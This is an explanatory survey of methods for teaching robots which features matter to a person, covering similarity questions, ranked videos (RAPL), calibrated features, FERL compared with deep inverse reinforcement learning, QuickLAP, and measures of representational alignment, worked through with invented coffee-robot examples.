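The shared embedding was about twice as good as an untrained network at predicting the two true features, height above the table and distance from the laptop (p < .0001). It also led to more accurate rewards (F(1,18) = 6.02, p = .025). The advantage was similar when the researchers left out a participant's own similarity answers and used only those of the other nine (p = .043), so a new user might not have to answer any similarity questions. But the improvement was much smaller than in simulation.

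The researchers also told the participants about the two features beforehand, which is help that a real user would lack. The study therefore doesn't test the main reason for asking similarity questions, which is that they may work for someone who can't say what the difference is.

### Ranking videos to train an image encoder

SIRL's network received exact positions and angles. A robot that works from camera images needs an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. Encoders trained on large image collections represent many details irrelevant to what a particular person wants. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) use the person's preferences to adjust the encoder, with a method called RAPL (representation-aligned preference-based learning).

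The person ranks three videos of the task from best to worst. The encoder should then place the second-best video closer to the best one than the worst video is. If i, j and k are the three videos in order, the model's probability of this is

P = exp(−d(i,j)) / (exp(−d(i,j)) + exp(−d(i,k)))

and training raises it. In their simulations, the researchers retrained only the last layer of the encoder, which outputs 32 numbers per image.

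The method computes d by optimal transport, which matches the images in one video to those in the other at the lowest total cost. In a hypothetical example, each video has two images. Matching first to first costs 0.1 and second to second costs 0.2, while the crossed matches cost 0.8 and 0.9. Each image has a weight of one half, so d is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, compared with 0.85 for the crossed matching. If d(i,j) is 0.15 and d(i,k) is 0.85, P is about 67%.

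The same calculation provides the reward. The robot compares its own video with the closest of several expert videos, and the reward for each image is minus its share of the distance between the two, here −0.05 and −0.10. This requires no further preferences. However, the matching does not depend on the order of the images, so a video and its reverse get the same distance. If someone wants the robot to put the cup down before it clears the plates, the robot can learn this only if individual images show the order.

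#### How much feedback it saved

A simulated Franka arm trained with RAPL on 150 ranked triplets from a simulated person pushed objects to a goal together, as the person preferred, about 70% of the time. This was comparable to training on the true reward. With only 25 triplets, it succeeded about 45% of the time. A network that learned the reward directly from the same 150 triplets reached no more than about 10%, and doubling its data to 300 helped only slightly. That network focused on the robot's arm and the background, whereas RAPL's encoder focused on the objects and the goal.

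The comparison slightly favors RAPL, because its reward also used ten expert demonstrations, which the direct method did not use. However, the demonstrations cannot fully explain RAPL's advantage, because other encoders with the same kind of reward also stayed at about 10% or below.

The 2023 experiments used only simulated people. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with a human user and a real Franka arm. The arm had learned three tasks from 100 demonstrations each, but often did them in ways the user disliked, such as putting its gripper inside a cup, touching a fork's tines or crushing a bag of chips. The user ranked 20 sets of videos per task. The researchers then used RAPL's reward to generate 200 artificial rankings and retrained the robot on them. The scores below are the share of 15 new set-ups in which the user approved of the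 result.

| Source of the rankings for retraining | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The user directly | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Directly learned reward | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Directly learned reward | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

RAPL and the 100 hand-made rankings both averaged 0.67, which is the basis for the claim that RAPL needs five times less human data. But the researchers didn't test fewer than 100 hand-made rankings, so the real saving could be smaller. With 15 trials per task, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials. RAPL's advantage over a reward learned directly from the same 20 rankings is large enough to be more convincing.

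### When a feature matters only sometimes

A person may know which feature matters but find it hard to describe how its importance changes with the situation. For example, a robot that uses a single weight for distance from the stove will be too careful when the stove is cold or too careless when it is hot.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues keep the weight fixed and change the feature. A calibrated feature is a small network that takes the original feature's value and the full state, and outputs a new value between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stove distance has a weight of 2 and a detour reduces the reward by 0.5. With a hot stove, the calibrated value is 0.1 for the short route over the stove and 0.9 for the detour. The detour gains 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which exceeds the 0.5 penalty, so the robot takes it. With a cold stove, both routes have a value of 1, so the robot takes the short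 one.

The person only judges in which of two states the robot better respects the feature. From her answers, the network learns which parts of the state change the feature's importance, so she doesn't have to specify them. For example, it learns that how much distance from the stove matters depends on the stove's heat but not on the laptop's position.

Simulated experiments compared this method with networks trained on overall preferences for up to 50 tasks. Both methods received the same number of training questions in advance, then a few preference questions about a new reward. After five preference questions, calibrated features ranked pairs of states correctly 5.9 to 14.9 percentage points more often when one feature depended on context, and 3.9 to 9.3 points more often when all three did. The tenfold reduction in preference questions requires about 100 earlier questions for each calibrated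 feature.

The 12 people in the user study taught the robot how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, and how the stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They then rated features trained on different numbers of their own answers, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 4 to 28, the uncalibrated features averaged 12.3. The average rose to 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100, so about 50 answers were enough for most of the improvement.

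People's preferences differed in ways a designer could easily miss. About half gave a general rule such as "the sharper, the further away". Others were more specific, including one participant who wanted the robot to keep further from a hotter stove unless it was holding a spatula.

In the simulations, the network sometimes failed to learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off, which was the case that motivated the method. The stove's heat was a random number between 0 and 1, so the training pairs would almost never have included a stove that was completely off. The user study had eight fixed heat levels, including "off", and the researchers did not see the same problem there.

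### Learning from what people choose to try

All these methods require people to answer questions before the robot does anything useful for them. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) instead collected data while 25 people customised a robot. Participants chose the videos, sounds and head movements that Kuri, a small wheeled robot, would use to signal what it was doing as it helped them find lost items. An interface showed up to 100 options at a time, and people could try any of them on the robot.

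The method, CLEA, treats options that someone tried as similar to one another and different from those they ignored. It forms triplets with two options from one group and one from the other, then trains an embedding with the same two-term loss as SIRL. Trying an option took about 9 seconds on average, while choosing the best of three options took 27. Participants tried about 73 options each and made about 15 such choices.

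Another 42 people then ranked new sets of signals. The researchers compared embeddings of five sizes for each of the three kinds of signal, measuring how quickly a weighted sum recovered a person's preferences. CLEA combined with training to reconstruct the signals did best in 12 of the 15 cases, and CLEA alone did best in one. Exploration data therefore seems most useful as an addition to other training.

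Trying something is also weak evidence of liking it, because people often tried signals that seemed unrelated to what they wanted, to find out what the robot could do. The method still worked for new users, probably because what one person tries out of curiosity can matter to another. Ignoring an option is even weaker evidence, since it counts as ignored even if the person never scrolled down to it. Dennler and colleagues add that people who already know a robot may have little reason to explore. For a coffee robot, the method would also need a way to show a hundred arm movements at a glance.

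### Comparing the questions

| Input | Effort in the studies | What it reveals | Can a person inspect the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which two of these three are alike? | 100 questions for each of ten people | Which differences matter, but not what is better | No |
| Which do you prefer? | 20 rankings per task for RAPL; 200 would take about a day | What is better for this person and task | Partly, from a map of the image areas the encoder uses |
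| Where does the robot better respect this feature? | 100 questions in an expected 8 to 10 minutes | How the situation changes one named feature | Yes, one feature at a time |
| Choosing what to try | About 9 seconds per choice | What people find worth a closer look | Partly, from similar examples |

The times come from different robots and interfaces, so they are only a rough guide. Ranking a real arm's behaviours is probably slow mainly because the arm has to perform each one first.

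For the coffee robot, the third question is the best choice if the person can name the feature. She gets something she can check, and her answers don't depend on how much she values that feature compared with others. If she can't name it, similarity questions make the most sense when many users can share the work, because a few dozen answers from one person are unlikely to be enough. Rankings suit a single task that a camera can observe and won't change much.

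### How the answers can mislead

#### Similarity in the wrong respect

Some participants in the SIRL study found the display deceptive, because two paths could look close together from one angle and far apart from another. If people keep judging by how paths look on the screen, the network learns to represent that appearance instead of distance from the laptop. Collecting many answers largely averages out occasional slips, but it doesn't remove errors that most people make in the same way. Bobu and colleagues suggest giving less weight to answers that took people a long time. This might help with difficult triplets, but not with ones where the wrong answer seems obviously right.

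A careful answer can also depend on how much weight a person gives each feature. Suppose path A is upright and far from the laptop, B differs from A only in tilt, by 0.6, and C differs from A only in laptop closeness, by 0.7. Someone who weights both features equally picks A and B as the most similar. Someone who cares half as much about laptop closeness as about tilt counts the 0.7 as 0.35 and picks A and C. Both people use the same features, but a shared embedding would have to fit their contradictory answers. Some participants said they struggled to balance the two features.

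#### Preferences that hide a feature

This problem is worse for preferences. Suppose a person's reward is −5 × tilt − 0.2 × laptop closeness, because her laptop is old and she doesn't worry about it much. She ranks three videos with tilts of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and laptop closeness of 1, 0.5 and 0. Their rewards are −0.7, −1.6 and −3.0, so she ranks the video where the robot passes over the laptop first. An encoder trained on rankings like these can fit them while encoding almost nothing about the laptop. If she buys a new laptop, only the weight on laptop closeness changes in her reward, but the robot may not have a usable laptop feature.

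Asking people for more than a choice between examples can help. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people also indicate which features of an example they prefer, and the method quickly converged on accurate rewards in simple visual and language tasks. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* adds a stated reason to each choice. It reports up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when conditions change, and up to twice the performance on new tasks. But people who can give a reason or point to a feature can often also describe it in words, so these additions help least when people can't say what is wrong.

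#### Numbers without names

The six numbers in SIRL's embedding can't be read individually as features such as "laptop closeness" or "tilt", because the loss depends only on distances between embeddings. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves those distances unchanged, so a network that stores laptop closeness in one number has the same loss as a rotated version that spreads it over all six. The SIRL study contains a hint that features did get mixed, since the learned rewards were slightly better for the six participants whose scenarios involved both features than for the group as a whole.

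This limits how a person can correct the robot's mistakes. If a written list contains a faulty laptop feature, she can find it, test it at a few positions, and replace or remove it with a sentence. An embedding has no separate entry to replace, so she can answer more questions, but each round of training may also change representations the robot had already learned correctly. Calibrated features avoid this because each one starts from a named feature and has its own network. In the user study, participants could move a slider for the stove's heat and watch the feature's values change across the table.

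## Learning features before weights, and the case for learning both together

Feature traces and similarity questions take time that a person could spend demonstrating the task itself, leaving the robot to work out the features and the weights together. In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues argue for working on the features first. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Weights cannot express a distinction that the features lack.
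2. Examples of a whole task contain little information about which features the person uses.
3. Input about the features themselves contains more.
4. Features carry over from one task to the next, so a person has to teach them only once.

In their review, Bobu and colleagues write that teaching features first "should require less overall supervision". They do not make the stronger claim, which these premises could also support, that a robot must have the right features before it learns any weights. They want researchers to work on representations in addition to the task.

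### How well the premises hold

The first premise is true of any fixed list of features. It implies that the features have to be right by the time the robot relies on its weights, but a method that revises both together could also meet that requirement. A network that receives raw sensor readings may not lack any distinctions. The review accepts this, but objects to the amount of data such a network needs. The strong claim therefore doesn't follow from the first premise, and the weak claim depends on the other three.

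Whether the second premise holds depends on how many examples there are and how much they vary. Many explanations fit one detour around a laptop, but far fewer fit a hundred demonstrations with the furniture in different places. Simple features also take fewer examples to learn than complicated ones.

The third premise is reasonable because a feature trace includes bad states that demonstrations mostly avoid, and it orders its states, whereas a demonstration is evidence only about the total reward of a path. But the person has to know what she is teaching and give enough input. SIRL's results were weak after 100 similarity questions because that was too little input.

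The fourth premise is true, but features learned in other ways can carry over too. For example, a network can learn from many tasks at once and then adapt to a new one with little data. Bobu and colleagues reply in the review that somebody then has to anticipate the future tasks, and so has to list tasks instead of features.

### Feature traces against deep reward learning

Bobu and colleagues (2022) tested the argument by comparing FERL, their method based on feature traces, with deep maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The deep method uses the same kind of loop as the original maximum entropy method, but a neural network computes the reward from raw positions. The network has to use demonstrations alone to learn both the features and how to combine them.

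#### How the researchers divided the input

Both methods learned rewards for a real seven-joint arm, using 27 position values. In the online experiments, the robot already had a tilt feature and one other feature but lacked a third. The missing feature was closeness to a laptop, height above the table or closeness to a person, depending on the task. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and the other known feature and no weight to tilt, so the methods also had to learn to ignore tilt.

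FERL received up to ten traces of the missing feature, plus pushes to set its weight. The deep method received up to ten demonstrations, and its network could also use the two known features. To make the demonstrations informative, the researchers varied their start and end points. Some demonstrations concentrated on the missing feature, some on the known one and some on both.

In the offline experiments, the robot started with no features, and the true reward depended on one, two or three. FERL received up to ten traces per feature and then one, two or three demonstrations in total. The deep method received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. Demonstrations averaged 64 recorded states and traces averaged 31. In the largest test, the deep method therefore learned from about 1,920 states and FERL from about 1,120.

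Comparing the methods by number of states favours the deep method but omits some of the information FERL received. A trace of 31 states gives 465 ordered pairs. By teaching three features separately, the expert also told the robot how many there were and which movements expressed each one, which the deep method had to learn without this help. The true reward was also a weighted sum of the same features, the form FERL assumes. The experiments therefore show how much a teacher who knows the features can help, but they don't measure how often people know them.

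#### What they measured

Bobu and colleagues used three measures:

- Reward error is the average squared difference between the learned and true rewards over 10,000 arm positions. The researchers first rescaled every reward to run from 0 to 1, because two rewards on different scales can lead to the same behaviour.
- Path quality is the true reward of the paths a robot plans with the learned reward, relative to that of the best paths. The researchers used 100 random pairs of start and goal positions.
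- Test probability is how likely the noisily rational model makes 100 truly optimal paths if it uses the learned reward.

The table gives the results for the first two. The last column, calculated from the F values, gives the share of the variation that the choice of method accounts for, excluding variation due to the other factors in the analysis.

| Who taught the features | Experiment | Measure | FERL against the deep method | Share of variation |
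|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Online | Reward error | Lower, F(1,595) = 335.5, p < .0001 | 36% |
| Expert | Online | Path quality | Better, F(1,596) = 15.0, p = .0001 | 2% |
| Novices | Online | Reward error | Lower, F(1,62) = 41.2, p < .0001 | 40% |
| Expert | Offline | Reward error | Lower, F(1,535) = 148.8, p < .0001 | 22% |
| Expert | Offline, two or three features | Path quality | Better, F(1,397) = 5.7, p = .0097 | 1% |
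| Novices | Offline | Reward error | No significant difference | |

(The F value in the fifth row corresponds to a p-value of about .017, so one of the two is probably a misprint, but the result is significant either way.)

#### Results with an expert teacher

With an expert teacher, FERL's rewards were much closer to the true ones than the deep method's were. In the online experiments, FERL's error fell steadily with more traces, while the deep method's error showed no such trend with more demonstrations. The deep method's results also depended more on which demonstrations it received (p = .0254). It learned roughly where the laptop or the person was, but not how to balance avoiding them against the other feature.

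The deep method did well on the one-feature task, where the reward depended only on height above the table. With enough demonstrations, it learned a good reward and its paths were as good as FERL's. The difference in path quality was not significant across all three offline tasks, but became significant when the researchers excluded the one-feature task. FERL was also ahead on the third measure except on that task, although the paper gives no significance test for this measure.

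The advantage was much smaller in path quality than in reward error. A planned path visits only a few of the 10,000 positions, so a reward can be wrong in many places without changing the path. Someone watching the robot do a familiar task may therefore notice little difference between the methods. The more accurate reward is likely to matter more when the furniture moves or the robot has to take an unusual route.

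The researchers also tested whether any small set of features would have helped simply because the robot had fewer numbers to learn. They fitted weights to between one and ten random features, each computed by an untrained network. These rewards were consistently worse than the deep method's, so FERL's advantage probably came from having the right features.

#### Results with novices

In the tests with novices, FERL used features that the 12 participants in the simulator study had taught. An expert provided the pushes or demonstrations that set the weights, and the deep method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. Despite this disadvantage, FERL had a much lower reward error than the deep method when only one feature was missing, but it had no reliable advantage when the whole reward depended on features from novices.

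Bobu and colleagues attribute the result to the simulator and the deep method's better data, and they expect a larger benefit when people can move a real arm. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. It also doesn't show how well the deep method would do with demonstrations from novices, who might be just as clumsy at giving them. The result supports the narrower conclusion that features from inexperienced teachers can be too inaccurate to be worth learning first.

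The 2024 review also cites Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2022), who found that an explicitly trained representation matched the person's up to 60% better than raw input did. This result supports training a representation explicitly, but it provides little evidence about whether to do so first, because they trained theirs on people's task data and automatically generated exercises together.

### Building features from demonstrations

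Some methods learn the features from the same demonstrations as the reward. The algorithm in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2010) starts with a large collection of simple component features. It joins them with "and" where this helps explain the demonstrated behaviour, and returns both the new features and a reward.

Suppose the components are "the cup is full" and "the cup is above the laptop". A person doesn't mind a full cup elsewhere or an empty cup above the laptop, but strongly dislikes a full cup above it. A weighted sum of the two components can't represent this preference. The first two cases require both weights to be zero, so the third gets no penalty either. With the combined feature "the cup is full and above the laptop", one negative weight is enough.

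These features can also carry over to new settings, even though they were not taught separately. Levine and colleagues note that the reward works in any new environment where the components are defined, and they demonstrated the learned driving behaviour on a stretch of highway not used in training.

However, someone still has to write the components, and if none of them involves the laptop, no combination of them will either. Bobu and colleagues (2022) add that the method works well for tasks with a limited number of distinct states, but is unsuited to continuous states such as the positions of a robot arm.

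A year later, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The method learns a nonlinear reward and the relevance of each feature at the same time, and it can use imperfect demonstrations. It selects and combines features already on the list.

#### Inferring features and weights together

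*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) also builds features by joining components. According to Bobu and colleagues' 2022 paper, the method uses Bayes' rule to infer the features and the reward jointly. The robot can then consider several explanations of people's behavior instead of committing to a list of features before observing it.

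An invented example shows the benefit. The robot considers two explanations equally likely. The person dislikes being close to either the laptop or the window, with a weight of −3 in each case. The laptop is next to the window, so the direct route has a closeness of 1 to both and the detour has a closeness of 0 to both. If she chooses the detour, both explanations remain at 50%, because each gives that choice a probability of 95%.

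Now somebody moves the laptop, and the route that avoids it passes the window. She again avoids the laptop. This choice has a probability of 95% under the laptop explanation and 5% under the window explanation, so Bayes' rule raises the laptop explanation from 50% to 95%. The robot has learned which feature matters without asking about features, but only because the laptop moved and both features were among the candidates. If nothing had moved, the laptop explanation would have stayed at 50% no matter how many detours the robot observed.

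#### Learning everything from a large amount of data

With enough varied data, deep networks can learn a reward or a behaviour directly from images or positions, so nobody needs to provide candidate features. According to the 2024 review, these networks perform well on tasks like those in their training data. Performing well across many new situations can take thousands of demonstrations per task. Comparisons and examples of finished tasks reduce this burden because they are easier to give than demonstrations.

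The amount of data needed depends on the reward, as the contrast between running and itch scratching in Tien and colleagues' experiments showed. The comparison with FERL stopped at 30 demonstrations, so it doesn't show how many the deep method would need to catch up.

### QuickLAP: words and pushes in one update

People often speak while they push a robot to correct it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses both the speech and the push to update the weights in a single step. It can infer which features in the robot's fixed list a correction is about, but it can't add new ones.

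When a person pushes the robot and says something, one language model marks each feature as relevant (r = 1) or irrelevant (r = 0). A second language model suggests a change μ in each feature's weight and gives its confidence in the suggestion. Both models receive the person's words, the current weights, a description of the scene, and the change in features that the push caused. Each weight then changes by

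(σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

where ΔΦ is the feature's total after the push minus its total before. The variance σ² is small if the language model is confident and large if it isn't. The number Λ sets how strongly the old weight resists change, and equals 1 / (α(r + ε)), where ε is a small constant. A feature that the first model marks as irrelevant therefore has a large Λ and barely changes.

The formula comes from adding three terms for each weight: the benefit of the push under the new weight, a penalty for moving away from the old weight, and a penalty for departing from the language model's suggestion. The robot picks the change that makes the total highest. If σ² is close to zero, the change is simply μ. If σ² is very large and the feature is relevant, the change is close to αΔΦ, the ordinary update from a push. (The sign is positive because the weights here belong to a reward instead of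 a cost.)

Suppose someone pushes the coffee arm away from the laptop and says, "Stay away from the laptop." The push lowers total laptop closeness by 1.25 but also raises total height by 1. Let α = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. All of these numbers are invented.

| Feature | r | μ | σ² | Change from the push alone | Change with QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop closeness | 1 | −2 | 0.1 | −0.25 | −1.42 |
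| Height | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.002 |

The person's words make the intended change larger and almost eliminate the unintended one. Two corrections would be enough for the robot to take the detour, compared with eight pushes in the earlier FERL example. If the person says only "Stay away!" and the language model returns μ = −0.5 and σ² = 10, the laptop weight changes by about −0.26, almost the same as from the push alone.

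#### Results in simulation and with drivers

Abi Nader and colleagues rescaled the learned and true weights and measured the squared difference between them. In a simulated task where an arm had to avoid a block, the error was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP. The error was 0.100 when language only selected the relevant features and the push set the change in weights, so selecting features hardly helped, and most of the improvement came from using language to suggest changes in weight.

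Selection helped more in a driving simulator with a traffic cone and a puddle, where it reduced the error from 0.594 to 0.303. The full method reduced it to 0.076, with a standard error of 0.109, so the result varied a lot with the wording of the instruction. The reduction of over 70% claimed in the abstract fits this driving scenario but not the arm task, where the reduction was 56%.

A version of QuickLAP that ignored the push in the final update did about as well as the full method in both simulations. Its language models still had information about how the push had changed the features, and the simulated instructions, such as "Avoid the obstacle", matched those features closely. Fifteen non-experts then corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and their own words. QuickLAP had significantly lower error than both the language version (p = .015) and pushes alone (p = .040), and participants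 preferred it to both. They also found it easier to understand than pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use.

Real people phrased things less neatly. Some said "move to the right lane", which matched no single feature, and one person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. Having both kinds of input gave the robot a way to limit such errors. The response takes about three to six seconds on the study's equipment, which may be too slow for urgent corrections.

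QuickLAP is good evidence for learning from both kinds of input at once when the robot's list of features is complete. If the robot has no phone feature, it can only link the words "mind my phone" to another feature or ignore them.

### Objections to teaching features first

#### The order looks circular

A feature matters only if its weight is not zero, so the robot seems to need the weights to know which features to learn. Part of this objection is easy to answer, because a person can start teaching once she knows that something matters, even if she doesn't know how much. A push that the robot's current features can't explain can show that something matters. A feature trace doesn't even specify whether the feature is good or bad.

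The shape of a feature is harder to get right. Someone teaching a robot to keep away from a laptop ends her trace where she feels comfortable, which might be 40 centimetres away on an empty table but 20 on a crowded one, where a wider detour would be a nuisance. The 20 centimetres would reflect her dislike of detours as well as her concern for the laptop. Teaching features in an uncluttered scene reduces this problem. Revising a feature after learning the weights can correct what remains, as FLEX does by alternating between editing features and relearning weights.

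#### Mistakes in a feature spread

If a robot keeps a faulty feature fixed, the fault affects every reward that uses the feature. In an invented example, the true laptop closeness is 0.8 on both sides of the laptop, but the robot has learned 0.8 on the left and 0.5 on the right. With the correct weight of −4, the penalty on the right is 2.0 instead of 3.2. A weight of −6.4 would correct the penalty on the right but raise the one on the left to 5.1, so no single weight makes both correct.

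Learning everything together can avoid this, because the feature can still change while the robot learns the reward. But the same mistake can occur inside a single large network, where it is harder to find. Repairing a separate feature once fixes it for every task that uses it. The objection is therefore a reason to check features before reusing them and to allow them to be revised later. It is strongest against combining several features taught by inexperienced people, as in the offline results with novices.

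#### People find out what they want as they teach

A person may not realise that she cares about the phone until she sees the robot carry coffee over it. She may also find that a feature she took the trouble to teach doesn't matter to her. The FERL studies can't show how often either happens, because the researchers told participants which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues' 2024 review suggests that the robot could also inform the person, for example about a useful tool that only it can see, and that the two could take turns informing each other until they share a representation.

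This objection counts against any method that treats all of a person's input as evidence of one unchanging preference. Joint learning usually does this too, and QuickLAP assumes that preferences stay the same within each interaction. Alternating between learning features and learning weights handles the problem better, provided the robot can discount old demonstrations that no longer reflect what the person wants.

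#### A pretrained model may already have the feature

Large models have learned about laptops, phones and spills before anyone uses them to control a robot. Teaching may then mean selecting the right features instead of building them, which should take much less input. If a model offers 100 features and exactly three matter, there are 161,700 possible sets of three, and 18 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers could in principle identify the right one.

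Research from 2025 and 2026 supports this for ordinary features with obvious names. Language models can select them from a list, as in QuickLAP, or write code for new ones, as in FLEX. The evidence is weaker for features inside the models. QuickLAP uses handwritten features, and its arm experiment shows that selecting the right ones may achieve little unless the robot also learns how to change their weights. Unusual preferences and exact distances are also still hard to get from a language model.

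Selecting a feature that the model already has makes the order of learning less important. If a person can identify the feature with a sentence in a few seconds, learning it together with its weight saves little time over teaching it first. The order still matters for features that the model lacks or gets slightly wrong.

### Choosing an order

A simple calculation shows how the number of tasks affects the choice. Suppose it takes F minutes to teach the features, a minutes per task to learn the weights afterwards, and b minutes per task to learn an equally good reward without separate feature teaching. For n tasks, teaching features first is quicker if

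F + na < nb, or n > F / (b − a)

With invented times of 30, 3 and 12 minutes, teaching features first saves time overall from the fourth task onwards. If a is not smaller than b, it never saves time. Teaching features first may be worthwhile even for one task if direct learning can't reach the same quality with the amount of data people are willing to give.

The other two considerations are how much data is available and whether people can name or show the features. Together they suggest the following rule, which no study has tested as a whole.

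| Situation | Suggested order |
|---|---|
| Little data, several tasks, and features that people can name or show | Separate: teach and check the features, then learn weights for each task |
| Little data, and features that people notice only when something goes wrong | Alternate: learn weights, add or repair a feature when input remains unexplained, then relearn the weights |
| Little data, and features that nobody can name | Separate, with similarity questions, if many users can share the answers; otherwise collect more data |
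| A complete list of features, and people who speak as they correct the robot | Joint, with a method such as QuickLAP |
| Thousands of varied examples, especially for a single task | Joint, with a network that learns its own features |

The 10 to 30 demonstrations in the FERL experiments count as little data, while end-to-end methods can require thousands. A designer with an amount in between can use the same examples to train one model that learns features before weights and another that learns both together, then compare the results on a table with a new layout.

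For the coffee robot, alternating is the best default because its owner can name the laptop, will probably think of the phone later, and won't give thousands of demonstrations. The designer could teach the robot tilt and laptop closeness before delivery, since most owners will need them, and leave the weights and any further features to the owner. Once the list of features seems complete, the robot could use both her words and her pushes to adjust the weights, and go back to learning features if her corrections stop making sense.

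## Checking whether the robot's features now match the person's

A coffee robot may steer around the laptop every morning and still have the wrong features. It may have learned to avoid the left side of the table, where the laptop has always stood, instead of the laptop itself. Good behaviour in a familiar room can't rule this out, so somebody has to compare the distinctions the robot makes with the ones its owner makes.

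In their 2024 review, which also argues for teaching features before weights, Bobu and colleagues set out four requirements for a robot's representation:

- It should capture everything that matters to the person for the task.
- It should leave out what does not matter.
- It should cost the person little time and effort to teach.
- It should be open to explanation, so that people can understand what the robot has learned.

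No kind of representation they review meets all four. Written lists may be incomplete, and raw sensor readings are hard to interpret. A graph of objects and their relations is readable, but someone has to build it, and the number of possible relations grows with the square of the number of objects. Sharing a robot adds another conflict, because the robot could combine the features of everyone in the household, but it would then have to learn each person's weights from a list that includes features only the others care about.

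### A score for how well the features match

Bobu and colleagues combine the requirements into one measure:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

As before, φ_H is the person's representation and φ_R is the robot's. The linear map F estimates each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's. The measure uses the F with the smallest total squared error over all situations, then subtracts λ for each robot feature, and higher scores are better.

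The error term covers the first requirement and the λ term covers the second. F has to be linear because of the third. A neural network might recover the person's features from a much messier representation, but the person would have to label many examples to train it. The fourth requirement has no term. Bobu and colleagues expect it to follow almost automatically, because a robot that can translate its features into the person's can show the person examples labelled with those translated features.

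In an invented example, the person has one feature, laptop closeness, with values of 0, 1 and 2 in three states, and λ is 0.1.

| Robot's features in the three states | Best linear map | Squared error | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | Halve the feature | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Leave it as it is | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 0.1 | −2.1 |
| 0, 2, 4 and two irrelevant features | Halve the first, ignore the others | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

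The first robot measures closeness on a different scale, which a weight can correct, so it loses only the 0.1 deducted for any single feature. The second robot's feature never changes, so its best estimate is the average, 1, and no weight could make it treat a cup above the keyboard differently from one at a safe distance. The third robot has all the information it needs but loses 0.2 for the two features that could mislead it.

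### What the score can miss

The most serious problem is that nobody can observe φ_H. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve their equation. They applied the measure, with λ = 0.0001, to data from their earlier experiments with feature traces and similarity questions, and the scores showed the same pattern as the original results. But they could calculate these scores only because they had defined the "true" features themselves.

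The sum also counts every state equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator tests two robots in 1,000 states. After the best linear map, one robot is right in 999 states but off by 1 when the cup is directly above the keyboard, for a total squared error of 1. The other is off by 0.05 everywhere, for a total of 2.5. The first robot gets the better score, although it is wrong in the one state where a spill would ruin the laptop. The measure also leaves out the person's weights, so an error in a feature she barely cares about counts as much as one in a feature she cares about a lot. The teaching risk of Haug and colleagues includes those weights, but the evaluator has to know them.

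The penalty is also hard to set. With λ = 0.1, adding 20 irrelevant features to the first robot in the table would lower its score to −2.1, matching the robot whose feature never changes. With λ = 0.0001, it would take 20,000 irrelevant features to make the two scores equal. The penalty is also the same whether an irrelevant feature varies independently of the laptop or always changes with it, although the second kind is much more likely to mislead the robot.

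If there are as many robot features as test states, the linear map can usually fit the person's values perfectly by coincidence. For example, three features that each only identify one of the three states would score −0.3, the same as the third robot. The evaluator therefore has to fit the map on some states and test it on others.

The map also can't add a constant. A robot that measures distance instead of closeness, with values of 2, 1 and 0, has exactly the right information but scores −4.9, far below the robot whose feature never changes. Adding a feature that always equals 1 raises the score to −0.2.

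### Other measures and why they disagree

Researchers in neuroscience, cognitive science and machine learning have compared representations in many other ways. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) brings this work together in a common framework. Two of the measures it describes are useful for comparison here.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't try to convert one set of features into the other. It calculates the distance between every pair of states in each representation and then checks whether the two sets of distances correlate. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables, K and L, of how similar the states are to one another in each representation:

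CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

HSIC measures how strongly two such tables vary together. In its usual linear form, CKA is 1 if the representations differ only by a shift, a rotation or an overall change of scale.

The table shows all three measures for the same invented example, in which the person's feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The last robot has one irrelevant feature with a large range.

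| Robot's features | Linear-map score (λ = 0.1) | RSA correlation | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0 | −4.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 4 and 0, 10, 0 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.12 |

The reversed feature scores perfectly on RSA and CKA because reversing it leaves all the distances unchanged. The last robot scores badly on them because its irrelevant feature dominates the distances, while a linear map can give that feature zero weight. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe a similar case in which one system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another does the reverse. The two systems represent the same information, and they score as identical under regression but very different under RSA.

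The more useful measure depends on how the robot will use its features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the robot can give an irrelevant feature a weight of zero, so the linear map with a constant added is the better guide. If the reward depends on distances between embeddings, as in RAPL, a large irrelevant feature can seriously distort the reward, and RSA is more likely to reveal it.

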